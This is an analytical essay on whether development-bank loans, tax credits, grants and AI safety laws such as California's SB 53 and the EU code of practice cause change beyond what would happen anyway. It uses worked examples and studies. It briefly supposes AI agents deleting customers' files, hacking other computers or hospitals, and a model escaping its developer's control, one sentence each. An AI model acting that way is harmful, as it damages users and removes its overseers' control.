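| Share that arrange refusals | Additional deals with refusals | Other deals with refusals | Probability that a deal with refusals is additional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| A quarter | 70% | 40% | 64% |
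| Half | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 50% |

If everyone arranges refusals, the bank learns nothing from them and its estimate returns to 50%. A bank that doesn't know about this will keep using 75%. At 57%, the expected benefit of the shoe factory falls from $7m to about $5.6m.

The problem could be worse than the table suggests. A company that could easily borrow from commercial banks probably knows more bankers, so it may get a letter of refusal more easily. If half the companies with non-additional projects arranged refusals and no companies with additional projects did, 60% of each kind of deal would come with a refusal, and the bank again could not use refusals to tell the two kinds apart.

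The development bank can protect itself by choosing the lenders and approaching them with the terms the company really needs. The 2018 framework provides some of this protection, since it calls for banks to check a company's claims against their own knowledge of the market. Approaching lenders takes time and could annoy the client. The lenders also have their own interests, and might claim they would have lent in order to discredit a subsidised rival.

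Asking people afterwards is not much more reliable. Carter and colleagues expect entrepreneurs to overrate their chances with private investors, though some, thinking the evaluator wants to hear it, will say they needed the development bank. Private investors who see that a project did well may say they would have backed it. An AI company that wanted a grant for safety testing could easily collect refusals by asking investors to pay for the tests and offering them nothing in return.

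### Easier to justify in Uzbekistan than in Poland

Kilpatrick reviewed documents from six multilateral institutions and interviewed their staff, and looked more briefly at four national ones. He found that investment officers made most of the judgements about additionality, sometimes with little evidence or clear reasoning. Some banks had economists outside the deal team review the claims. But once a loan was made, monitoring of what the bank had promised to add was generally "weak, patchy and uncoordinated".

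He also thought ordinary development bank loans had become harder to justify. Between 1990 and 2017, private bank credit more than doubled as a share of the economy in Brazil, China, India, Mexico and South Africa. The development banks responded by relying more on non-financial claims. Kilpatrick says more concrete evidence of the decline is needed, and growth in credit can't show whether any particular firm could have borrowed.

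Evaluators often arrive five years or more after the loan, when it is almost impossible to find out what the market would have offered. They may have to rely on indirect signs, such as a borrower repaying early. Early repayment could mean that commercial lenders had been willing to lend all along, or that they became willing once the project was making money.

*Additionality as a catalyst for change* (2025), by evaluators at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), draws on 86 evaluations from several banks. It finds that financial additionality is usually greatest at the start and fades as private finance develops. The EBRD's early infrastructure projects in countries such as Poland and Greece were additional, but later ones were harder to justify. In Uzbekistan, where the EBRD made some of the first loans in local currency, additionality remained high. The evaluators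 also found gaps in the paperwork for individual projects and asked for better justification for repeat loans to the same client. They did not estimate what share of loans were additional.

This pattern can at least help a bank set the starting probability that a loan is additional. A bank could begin at 80% for a first loan in local currency in Uzbekistan and at 20% for a fifth loan to the same Polish company. Refusals by two lenders would then raise the probability for the Polish loan only to 43%.

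### Pioneering loans, advice and standards

When asked for stronger evidence, the banks can reasonably reply that there is sometimes nothing to compare their loans with. According to the 2018 framework, less developed markets may have no published interest rates to set against a bank's own. A bank that makes the first long-term loan in a country's currency has no similar loans to study, and their absence may be the best evidence that the loan was needed. If outsiders insisted on a comparison group, the banks would have to lend only in places like Poland, where comparisons are easy and additionality is low.

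A bank can make almost any loan count as pioneering by defining the market narrowly enough. The framework counts a financial structure as innovative if it is new to a particular market, even if it is common elsewhere. The Clean Development Mechanism had the same weakness when it accepted projects for being the first of their kind. A loan can also be the first only because the development bank moved a few months before a commercial lender that was about to do the same.

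The banks also argue that their advice and higher standards should count, not just their money, and some of this is easier to check. An evaluator can compare a factory's safety rules before the loan with those in the loan contract, then visit to see whether the company follows them. This comparison shows the loan's effect only if the rules would otherwise have stayed the same. If the factory's European customers were about to demand the same changes, the loan only made them happen sooner.

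The loan may not be additional even when the advice is. If a commercial bank would have lent the $10m, the development bank could sell the company its advice and let the commercial bank lend. The development bank needs to lend the money itself only if the company would refuse the higher standards without the cheaper loan.

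## Tax credits and grants for AI safety research

A tax authority has to give a credit to every company that meets the written rules, whereas a development bank judges each loan separately. The authority doesn't assess whether a particular company would have done the research anyway. The rules set the baseline by formula, usually from the company's spending in earlier years.

In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation began asking Republicans in Congress to put a tax credit for AI safety into that year's budget bill, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The group's memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, proposes a 25% credit for research in eight areas: security, safety, alignment with human values, transparency, governance, fairness, data privacy, and collaboration between people and AI. Developers could claim the credit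 only in years when they spent more on this research than in the year before. The credit would expire after ten years.

The developer would also have to publish its findings, minus any dangerous details, and maintain a safety framework, which is a public policy on the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's explanation of its proposal, Haykel points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such frameworks. The framework requirement would therefore have changed little at the companies with the most to claim. The publication rule might have changed more, because a developer that would have done the research anyway but kept it secret would have to publish the results to get the credit.

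### All of the spending, or only the increase?

The memo doesn't make clear whether the 25% credit applies to everything a developer spends on safety research or only to the increase over the previous year. Haykel's worked example suggests it applies to everything. An imaginary developer spends $40m on qualifying research and receives $10m, with no mention of what it spent the year before. On that reading, the previous year's spending is only the level a developer must exceed to qualify. But Haykel also writes that this requirement keeps the credit from subsidising existing research, which would be true only if the credit covered the increase alone.

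Suppose a developer spent $100m on safety research last year and would have spent $150m this year without a credit. With the credit, it spends $155m.

| | Credit on all spending | Credit on the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Spending that earns the credit | $155m | $55m |
| Cost to the government | $38.75m | $13.75m |
| Additional research | $5m | $5m |
| Cost per additional dollar | $7.75 | $2.75 |

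The second version is much cheaper, but $12.5m of its $13.75m still goes to growth that would have happened anyway, because last year's spending is a poor baseline for a company growing by half every year.

If the credit covers all spending, the hurdle also means that a small increase in spending can earn a large credit. A developer that spends $100m two years running gets nothing in the second year, but if it spends $101m in the second year it gets $25.25m, so it has a strong incentive to find the extra million. A developer with a steady budget could also move work between years. If it alternated between $80m and $120m instead of spending $100m every year, it would collect $30m every second year for the same total research.

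Haykel introduces another ambiguity by calling the $10m the "tax-exempt portion" of the developer's income. A $10m credit cuts the tax bill by $10m, but exempting $10m of income from America's 21% corporate tax saves only $2.1m. If Haykel means an exemption, the 25% credit is worth about 5%.

A company that makes a loss has no tax bill for a credit to reduce. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, so an ordinary credit might be worth nothing to it for years. Haykel suggests that the government could pay such companies in cash or let them sell their credits.

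### When this year's research raises next year's base

The United States has had a general research credit since 1981, and it has always covered only spending above a base. Rao and Simcoe, in *Tax Incentives for Research & Development*, describe how the first version went wrong. Its base was a company's average research spending over the previous three years or half its current spending, whichever was higher. Economists call this a moving base because each year's research spending counts toward the base for later years.

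The problem is easiest to see if the base is simply last year's spending, as it would be if the safety credit covered only the increase. An extra dollar of research this year earns 25 cents. It also raises next year's base by a dollar, so next year's credit is 25 cents lower. At a discount rate of 10%, losing 25 cents next year is like losing 22.7 cents today:

value of the credit on an extra dollar = 0.25 − 0.25 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.023

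So a credit advertised at 25% is worth about 2 cents on the dollar. With a three-year average, the company loses a third of the 25 cents in each of the next three years, so the credit on an extra dollar of spending is worth about 4 cents. Both figures assume the company's spending will also be above its base in the later years.

The developer in the example would still collect about $12.5m for growth it had already planned. But it would gain almost nothing by adding the extra $5m, so it probably wouldn't add it.

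The 1981 rules even gave some companies a reason to cut research further. If a company's research spending had fallen below its base, an extra dollar earned no credit but still raised the base for later years.

In 1989 Congress changed the research tax credit so that a company could do more research without raising its own base. The new base was a fixed percentage of the company's recent average sales, set by the share of sales it had spent on research between 1984 and 1988. The drawback, as Rao and Simcoe note, is that the old percentage becomes less meaningful as a company merges or changes its business.

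A base tied to sales would mean little for AI developers from the start. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025. If its base had grown in line with sales, Anthropic would have needed twelve times as much safety research to earn any credit. Averaging sales over several years would reduce this effect, but the base would still depend mostly on chatbot sales.

Companies without enough history received a standard percentage under the 1989 rules. Nobody knows what the standard percentage for safety research should be.

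The moving base has since returned because it is simple to calculate. American companies can now choose a credit of 14% on research spending above half of their average for the previous three years. In 2013, claims under this option covered 69% of all qualifying research. Other tax rules at the time reduced the credit's value to 9%, and it fell to 5% because extra spending also raised the base for later years.

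Canada and France avoid the problem by giving a credit on all qualifying research, though the credit may stop or drop to a lower rate above a set limit. This keeps the full incentive to spend an extra dollar, but the government also subsidizes every dollar the company was going to spend anyway.

### How much research do credits buy?

Economists usually judge a research credit by its additionality ratio, the extra research it causes divided by the tax revenue it costs. In the example, the ratio is 0.13 for a credit on all spending and 0.36 for a credit on the increase in spending. Rao and Simcoe cite two reviews that put the ratio for real credits at about 1.

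One of the highest estimates comes from *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023), which used British tax records for 5,700 smaller firms. Britain gives a more generous credit to firms below a size limit, so the study compared firms just under the limit with firms just over it, much as Aspelund and Russo compared narrow winners and losers in the farmland auctions. According to Rao and Simcoe's summary, each pound of lost tax revenue produced £2.30 of extra research. A 1% fall in the cost of research raised spending by 4.1%.

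That is good evidence for smaller firms, but the leading AI developers are very large. Rao and Simcoe also cite a 2025 study by Appelt and colleagues of firms in 14 countries. A 1% fall in the cost of research raised the amount done by 1.4% at small firms but by only 0.5% at large ones. This is partly because small firms often have good projects they can't finance without a credit. The best-known AI developers can raise billions from investors.

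Applying the large-firm figure to the example gives a rough estimate that a 25% credit on all spending would raise safety research by about 12.5%, from $150m to about $169m. The credit would cost $42m and produce $19m of additional research, or about $2.25 per additional dollar. That is less than the $7.75 in the table, but nobody has measured whether safety research responds to its cost in the same way as ordinary research.

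A credit can be worthwhile even if its ratio is below 1. Rao and Simcoe give the example of a project that costs $10, is worth $4 to the company and is worth $20 to society. The company won't pay for it alone, but a $6 subsidy would be enough for it to go ahead, and society would be better off. Safety research may often be like this, because one company's findings can prevent accidents at another.

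But extra spending doesn't always produce extra research. If few people can do the work, a credit may mostly raise their pay. Rao and Simcoe mention this concern about scientists and engineers in general, and it seems at least as serious for a field as small as AI safety. A tax authority would record the higher salaries as an increase in safety spending.

### Relabelling in China

Companies can also relabel other spending as research. The best-known measurement of this is *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021). China gave firms a lower tax rate once their research spending passed a threshold. A firm just short of the threshold could save a lot of tax by reporting slightly more research, so relabelling should be most common among those firms. If a firm is only moving costs between lines of its accounts, its other reported costs will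 fall as its reported research spending rises.

Chen and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of reported research was relabelled, according to Rao and Simcoe. The policy still made firms more productive, and its benefits probably exceeded its costs if the research also helped other firms. Rao and Simcoe think a quarter is probably an upper limit for countries with weaker incentives and better auditors. They note that a similar study in Canada found no clear evidence of relabelling.

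Suppose the AI developer spends $150m on safety research, as it would have without a credit, but also relabels $50m of product work as safety research. A quarter of its reported $200m is then relabelled, as in China. The relabelling earns the company another $12.5m, whether the credit covers all spending or only the increase. The company can collect that $12.5m every year if the credit covers all spending, but only once if it covers the increase, because the $50m becomes part of next year's base.

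The Chinese estimate could be too low for AI safety. A Chinese firm that recorded office costs as research was misreporting them, and a good auditor could catch it, but an AI developer might be able to claim product work as safety research without misreporting anything. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably is alignment work, and it also improves the product. Better protection for customers' data counts as privacy research, and a company may need it to sell to banks. Almost any improvement to the way people use a chatbot could count as research on collaboration between people and AI.

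American tax inspectors already check whether work involves real experiments and technical uncertainty. This test helps separate research from routine work, but capability research passes it easily. To tell capability research from safety research, inspectors would have to decide what the work was for. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that regulators can detect and measure computing power but have more trouble telling which research it is used for. Real safety research can also make models more capable.

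The requirement to publish would help other researchers see whether a project had anything to do with safety, but not whether the company would have done it without the credit.

### The case for a credit

Two law professors, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, make the fullest argument for a safety tax credit in *Racing to Safety*. They estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. The companies keep most of the profit from a powerful model, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a disaster. American politicians are reluctant to impose rules that might help China catch up, but a tax credit makes safety research more profitable without making other research less profitable.

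The plan also includes tax breaks for customers who buy safe AI products. If a developer turned out to be unsafe, the government would take back the developer's tax benefits and spend the money on public safety research.

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, answers the objection that AI companies already have plenty of money. Drug companies did too in 1983, when Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act, which gave them a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Hundreds of drugs for rare diseases followed. On this view, a tax credit for AI safety research is meant to influence where a research director puts the next team of engineers or the next cluster of chips.

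The number of drugs approved doesn't show how many the credit caused, since some would have appeared without it. The comparison also makes the AI credit look better than it should, because drugs are easier to assess. An inspector can check whether a drug treats a rare disease, and a regulator decides whether it works. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier version of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's article, notes that AI safety has no such clear endpoint. The earlier version proposed starting with broad categories of spending that officials could verify and refining them as the field matured.

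The research director is also harder to influence than the drug comparison suggests. Suppose a safety project costs $10m and is worth $8m to the company. A 25% credit turns a $2m loss into a $500,000 gain, so the company should go ahead if it has spare staff and chips. But if the same team could do $10m of capability research worth $15m, the company would still choose the capability research. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic acknowledges in the draft prospectus for its stock market listing that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

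Arbel accepts that the most serious objection is the difficulty of separating safety research from capability research. He answers that companies would have to document their work and submit to audits, as the longer article sets out. He also argues that companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to use an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy to that work, especially when exposure would damage their reputation.

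This is a reasonable answer to one kind of gaming, in which a company takes money for safety research and spends it on something else. Relabelling is much simpler, because the company carries on with the research it had already planned and describes some of it differently on a tax form. In the example, that brings in $12.5m for a few weeks of accountants' time. The threat to the company's reputation is also weaker when the new description is arguably true.

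### Twenty per cent of what?

Supporters of a safety credit often cite OpenAI's broken promise to its Superalignment team as evidence that companies need an incentive. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, mostly from specialised chips.

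Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company's Superalignment team never received close to the promised share. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, that the team's share was far below 20%, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned, and did not respond to Kahn's questions.

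The size of the shortfall is less certain. Arbel writes that OpenAI left the team with only 1% to 2%, but Kahn's article gives those numbers as part of one possible interpretation of the 20%, not as a measurement. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

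If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, the promise for the first year could have been anything from 1,000 to 20,000 chips. The promise covered a share of the compute secured by that date, not compute OpenAI acquired later. If the company went on to own a million chips, it could keep the promise with 20,000 of them, or 2% of its compute. Americans for Responsible Innovation's memo describes the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's "compute budget", which could mean a much larger amount.

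A public pledge can be a misleading baseline for a tax credit, because the company might not have kept it. In OpenAI's case, suppose the team would have received 2,000 chips without a credit, and a credit persuaded the company to provide 10,000. Measured against a baseline of 20,000 based on the pledge, the credit would appear to have achieved nothing, even though it increased the team's compute fivefold. Companies would also stop making pledges if doing so reduced their tax credits.

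Using last year's actual spending as the baseline avoids relying on promises, but someone still has to price the compute. A developer that owns its chips could value an hour of chip time at its running cost, perhaps $2, or at what a customer would pay, perhaps $4. Switching from the first method to the second would double the reported cost of the same research, which is enough to exceed the threshold set by the previous year's spending.

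Later disclosures haven't made the base much easier to measure. Anthropic's draft prospectus doesn't give the company's spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express. The company said in a blog post that 6% of its research and development compute went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. But the company decides what counts as safety, and one week may not represent a year, particularly if the company tests its models most heavily just before a release.

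Gan estimates from the company's accounts that serving paying customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. At least 73% therefore went on everything else, including research, internal use and free use of the chatbot. Safety work is part of that 73%, but the accounts don't show how much.

### Cheaper permits for safer developers

Rewards for safety can also depend on how safe a developer is now instead of how much its spending has grown. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph's 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, proposes permits for the compute used in the most dangerous training runs. A regulator would cap the number of permits, and developers could trade them. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and safer developers would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute.

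Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute and permits cost $1m each. A developer with strong safeguards might need 80 permits and one with weak safeguards 120, so the safer developer pays $40m less. It gets this discount even if it would have had the same safeguards anyway.

Whether a developer would have adopted its safeguards anyway matters less with permits than with a tax credit. If the safer developer's run is a third less dangerous, it should need a third fewer permits, whatever the reason for its safeguards. The regulator has to measure the risk correctly but doesn't have to estimate what the developer would have done otherwise. The limit applies to total risk, as the sulphur dioxide cap applies to total emissions.

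Measuring risk badly would have serious consequences, though. If every developer qualified for the 80-permit rate, 100 permits would cover 125 units of compute instead of 100. That is fine if the safeguards have cut the risk of each unit by a fifth, but otherwise the discount allows more dangerous training. Christoph acknowledges that compute isn't the same thing as harm, and that developers might split up training runs to stay below the threshold.

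Competition could also undermine the discount. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen (2023) modelled competing developers who divide their money between safety and performance. Subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer often made the outcome safer, but subsidising one only slightly more careful than its rivals could often make things worse. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the same model, explains that developers can't use the money they spend on safety to keep up with rivals. A discount for the second-placed developer might therefore make the race closer and leave every developer with less to spend on safety.

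### Paying for tests the company had already planned

A grant can pay for research that a 25% credit would not make worthwhile for a company. Suppose a safety project costs $10m and is worth $4m to the company, the same proportions as in Rao and Simcoe's example. The credit lowers the cost to $7.5m, so the company still turns the project down. A funder could cover the $6m difference between the project's full cost and its worth to the company. But the company would also like $6m towards a project worth $11m to it, which it would have funded without help, and only the company knows which kind of project it is proposing.

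If the company would have paid for the work anyway, the grant's effect depends on how the company uses the money it saves. Suppose a developer plans to spend $150m on safety, including $10m on testing whether its model could help hackers, and a charitable foundation offers to pay for the tests.

| What the company does with its own $10m | Company's safety spending | Total safety spending | Additional |
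|---|---|---|---|
| Spends it on other safety work | $150m | $160m | $10m |
| Spends half of it on other safety work | $145m | $155m | $5m |
| Spends it on training the next model | $140m | $150m | $0 |

In all three cases, the tests would have happened without the grant. An evaluator would judge the grant a failure every time by looking only at the tests, or a success every time by looking only at the foundation's receipts.

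Which row is most likely depends on why the company spends money on safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes some developers as having a safety budget, meaning they will accept safety measures up to a certain total cost and choose the ones that reduce risk most for the money. If a foundation pays for one of those measures, such a developer can afford another, as in the first row.

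Other developers act mainly to satisfy regulators, worried employees or the public. They choose whatever does that at the lowest cost, even if another option would reduce risk more. If the hacking tests are enough to satisfy these groups, a grant for the tests removes the company's reason to spend its own $10m on safety, which makes the third row more likely. Redwood Research expects both kinds of behaviour, so a funder can't assume either.

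### Charities that stop asking

Economists have measured crowding out among charities, where grants and donations are easier to observe than a company's plans. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (2011), Andreoni and Payne studied more than 8,000 American charities and estimated that government grants reduced private donations by about 75% of the grant's value. At that rate, a $10m grant would leave a charity with about $2.5m more in total.

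Almost all of the fall in donations came from charities fundraising less once they had the government's money. Donors hardly reacted to the grants themselves. This is easier to fix than a loss of donor interest, because a funder can require the charity to keep fundraising or to match part of the grant.

The 75% figure doesn't show what an AI company would do, since a company pays for safety research out of its own funds. But something similar could happen within a company. The head of a safety team who has just received $10m from a foundation may ask the chief executive for less next year, or the chief executive may cite the grant when turning down a request for more money. The figure is more relevant to the independent non-profit groups that do much of the outside research on AI safety. If a large foundation fully funds one of them, the group has less reason to look for other donors.

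A donor can crowd out other donors too. Suppose two foundations would each pay for the same $5m project. Whichever pays first frees the other's $5m, so the effect of its grant is whatever the other foundation does with that money. Both can be satisfied if the money goes to another good safety project, but if it goes to an art museum, the first foundation has in effect given $5m to the museum.

### Safety research that sells

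By 2026 AI companies had strong commercial reasons to do some kinds of safety research themselves. An AI agent that deletes customers' files or breaks into somebody else's computers could drive customers away and expose the company to lawsuits. If a company keeps spending on such problems until more work would be unprofitable, a donor who funds a solution to one of them mostly saves the company money.

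This gives donors a reason to avoid research that a developer would probably produce within a few months. They could instead fund work that no company can profit from, such as ways to verify that countries are keeping to an AI treaty, or alignment approaches that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if they worked. But a rule against commercially useful research, like the strictest test for carbon credits, would exclude some good work that companies were never going to do.

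A grant for commercially useful research can also be additional in ways that the company's budget doesn't show. If the donor publishes a testing method, every developer can use it, including those that would never have paid for it. The method might also be ready six months earlier, in time to test a dangerous model. Outside researchers may look harder for embarrassing results than a company that wants its model to pass. A funder could improve the odds that a grant is additional by asking how many developers would use the work, how soon the first would otherwise have done it, and whether that developer would have shared it.

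A more pessimistic argument is that some safety research reduces the pressure for more. Small, visible accidents alarm companies and governments, which may then spend more on safety or pass stricter laws. If a donor pays for research that prevents these accidents without removing the underlying danger, companies may feel less need to act. A $10m donation could then displace more than $10m worth of safety work by others.

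This could happen, but it would be very hard to show, because someone would have to estimate both how many accidents the research prevented and how governments would have responded to them. Governments might also have passed bad laws in response, or people might have got used to the accidents. Even an accident that serves as a useful warning can hurt someone. This possibility seems a better reason to favour research on serious dangers than to leave small ones unfixed.

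A funder judging a particular grant would learn most from decisions the company made before the grant was on offer, such as OpenAI's rejections of the Superalignment team's requests for compute. The team made those requests because it needed the chips, not to impress a foundation, so the rejections are more convincing than the refusal letters a company might collect for a development bank. A foundation that had seen them in early 2024 would have had good reason to think that OpenAI wasn't about to pay for the work itself. Such rejections would be weaker evidence once companies learned that they could attract a grant, because a manager who wanted outside money would then have a reason to say no.

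## AI safety laws and codes that match existing company practice

A law can require companies to do what they already do. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish a safety framework and follow it. Two months earlier the European Union had published a code of practice with a similar requirement. Some leading developers had been publishing frameworks since 2023, so the two rules may have changed very little.

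In the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, California's legislators called the frameworks an "industry best practice" that major developers had adopted voluntarily. But they objected that some developers still didn't report enough to protect the public. An evaluator who only counted frameworks would therefore miss any improvement in reporting, the change that legislators wanted most.

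### What the two rules require

SB 53's main duties, including writing a safety framework, apply to companies with more than $500m in yearly revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1bn of damage. It must also describe how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, and how it protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer decides most of the framework's content, but a court can fine the developer up to $1m each time it breaks that framework.

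The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires more of signatories. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law. Signatories promise to define measurable risk levels, and to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model. The legal duties behind the code have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

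According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), California requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, while the code has them give theirs to the AI Office.

### Nine elements, seven developers

An evaluator can apply the Clean Development Mechanism's common-practice test by comparing the laws and codes with the frameworks companies already had. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that tests AI models, checks twelve companies' frameworks for nine elements. The table covers the seven largest American developers on METR's list: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

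| Element | SB 53 | EU code | Missing from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability levels that trigger safeguards | Describe | Required | None |
| Protection of model weights | Describe | Required | None |
| Safeguards on released models | Describe | Required | None |
| Conditions for halting a release | Describe how safeguards affect the decision | Required | None |
| Oversight of the framework | Describe | Required | None |
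| Updates to the framework | Yearly review | Yearly assessment | None |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | Not specified | Required | xAI |
| Set times for testing | Not specified | Required | xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | Not specified | Required | Amazon, xAI |

All seven companies already had the first six elements, which include everything in the table that SB 53 requires. Only the EU code requires the last three, which some companies met and others didn't. So on a common-practice test, SB 53 added almost nothing to what these frameworks covered, while the EU code went beyond Amazon's and xAI's frameworks.

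Most of the frameworks are old enough for this comparison. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) dates those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon to between February and May 2025, before the EU published its code. Google DeepMind's latest version came out a week before SB 53 became law. METR (2025) also listed oversight and updates as common elements in its March edition.

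But the table shows only whether a framework covers a topic, not how well. Meta's framework has capability levels, for example, but a model reaches the critical level only if a disaster couldn't happen without that model. Companies may also break the promises in their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly and did worst on protecting model weights. All seven frameworks cover weight protection, so a duty to provide it looks redundant, but it may be the duty that most needs enforcement.

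### Duties that were new

Some of the duties in SB 53 could not have been common practice. No company could have reported serious AI incidents through the system run by California's Office of Emergency Services, because the law required the office to set it up. Developers now have 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

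The code gives a developer two days to report that its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cyberattack and ten for a death. The developer must also give independent evaluators free access to its most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and must not retaliate if they publish what they find. Some developers may already have given outsiders this kind of access, so the duty may have been new only for the others.

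SB 53 protects employees who report dangers to the authorities. Companies had not promised this protection in their voluntary commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Putting an existing promise into law can matter too. If a developer's framework under SB 53 included a promise like the one OpenAI made to its Superalignment team, breaking it could lead to a fine.

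### Frameworks published in advance

Companies may have adopted the existing practices because they expected a law. The International AI Safety Report counted at least 12 companies with frameworks by November 2025, more than half of which had announced theirs that year. Those companies knew that the EU's duties would start in August. If that is why they published their frameworks, a common-practice test would wrongly indicate that the rules came too late to change anything.

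The Seoul commitments are another possible cause. Sixteen companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and four joined later. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, after both the summit and the AI Act becoming law. Naver, from South Korea, and G42, from the United Arab Emirates, also published frameworks but haven't signed the EU code, which fits the Seoul explanation slightly better. Still, the EU and California could be responsible for none, some or all of the frameworks published in 2025.

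The earliest frameworks are better evidence of what companies do without a law. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed later that year, and Google DeepMind published its own in the month of the Seoul summit. Even these companies may have hoped to head off stricter rules or influence them. We also can't infer from these three what other companies would have done, since the first to act are likely to be those that care most about safety.

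### Stopping a retreat

A law that changes nothing at first can still have an effect later, if companies would otherwise have stopped doing what it requires. Suppose five developers all pay outsiders to test their models, and a law then makes this compulsory. Suppose also that, without the law, two of them would have dropped the tests in the second year and one more in the third.

| Year | Developers testing with the law | Without the law | Effect |
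|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

An evaluator who applied a common-practice test in the first year would call the law useless.

SB 53 does less to prevent a retreat than the law in this example, because a developer can rewrite its framework at any time. If the change is significant, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a retreat would be public but still legal. The fines may even encourage a retreat, since a developer can avoid them by removing a commitment it might otherwise break.

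The EU code is stricter. It requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, a log of changes with the reasons for them, and an unredacted copy for the AI Office within five business days of an update. But the developer still sets its own test of acceptable risk. The code also defines best practice by what developers accept, so if they all lowered their standards together, the code's standard could fall too.

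In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with version 3.0, which dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. SB 53 was already in force and Anthropic had signed the EU code, but neither preserved the pledge.

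SB 53 had never required it. The code does cover development, but the Commission couldn't enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models for another five months. TensorFeed, a technology site, reports that Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, and that OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. The report is unsigned and thinly sourced. If it is right, SB 53 requires these companies to follow their compliance documents but leaves them free to rewrite their better-known policies.

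Anthropic's revision alone can't show whether the rules locked anything in. If SB 53 were working, a company in retreat would drop the promises that the act doesn't require and keep the rest. Anthropic's actions are consistent with that, but they are equally consistent with the company never having wanted to drop anything else. Anthropic also didn't need the pledge in order to pause, since it reported pausing some of its riskier training in August 2026.

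### If a rival lowers its safeguards

Several frameworks allowed companies to weaken their commitments well before 2026. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen frameworks (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) refer in some way to the risk a model adds beyond competitors' models. A company could therefore lower its safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones.

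Companies have added or broadened these clauses over time. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for global catastrophe. Its October 2024 policy allowed this if a rival had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. To use it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the rival's position, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk and remain more protective than the rival.

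A company that uses the clause is arguing that its safeguards are non-additional, because the harm would happen anyway through someone else's model. Suppose 100 criminals want an AI model's help to hack into hospitals, and a rival's model will help anyone. If all 100 would switch to the rival, the company's safeguards prevent nothing. If 30 of them have never heard of the rival's model or can't get it to work, the safeguards stop those 30. The company is unlikely to know which case is true, and it saves money by assuming that all 100 would switch.

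Williams and colleagues also point out that some risks add up. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, a second could double the danger. Accidental harm, such as from bad medical advice, affects more people as more people use unsafe models.

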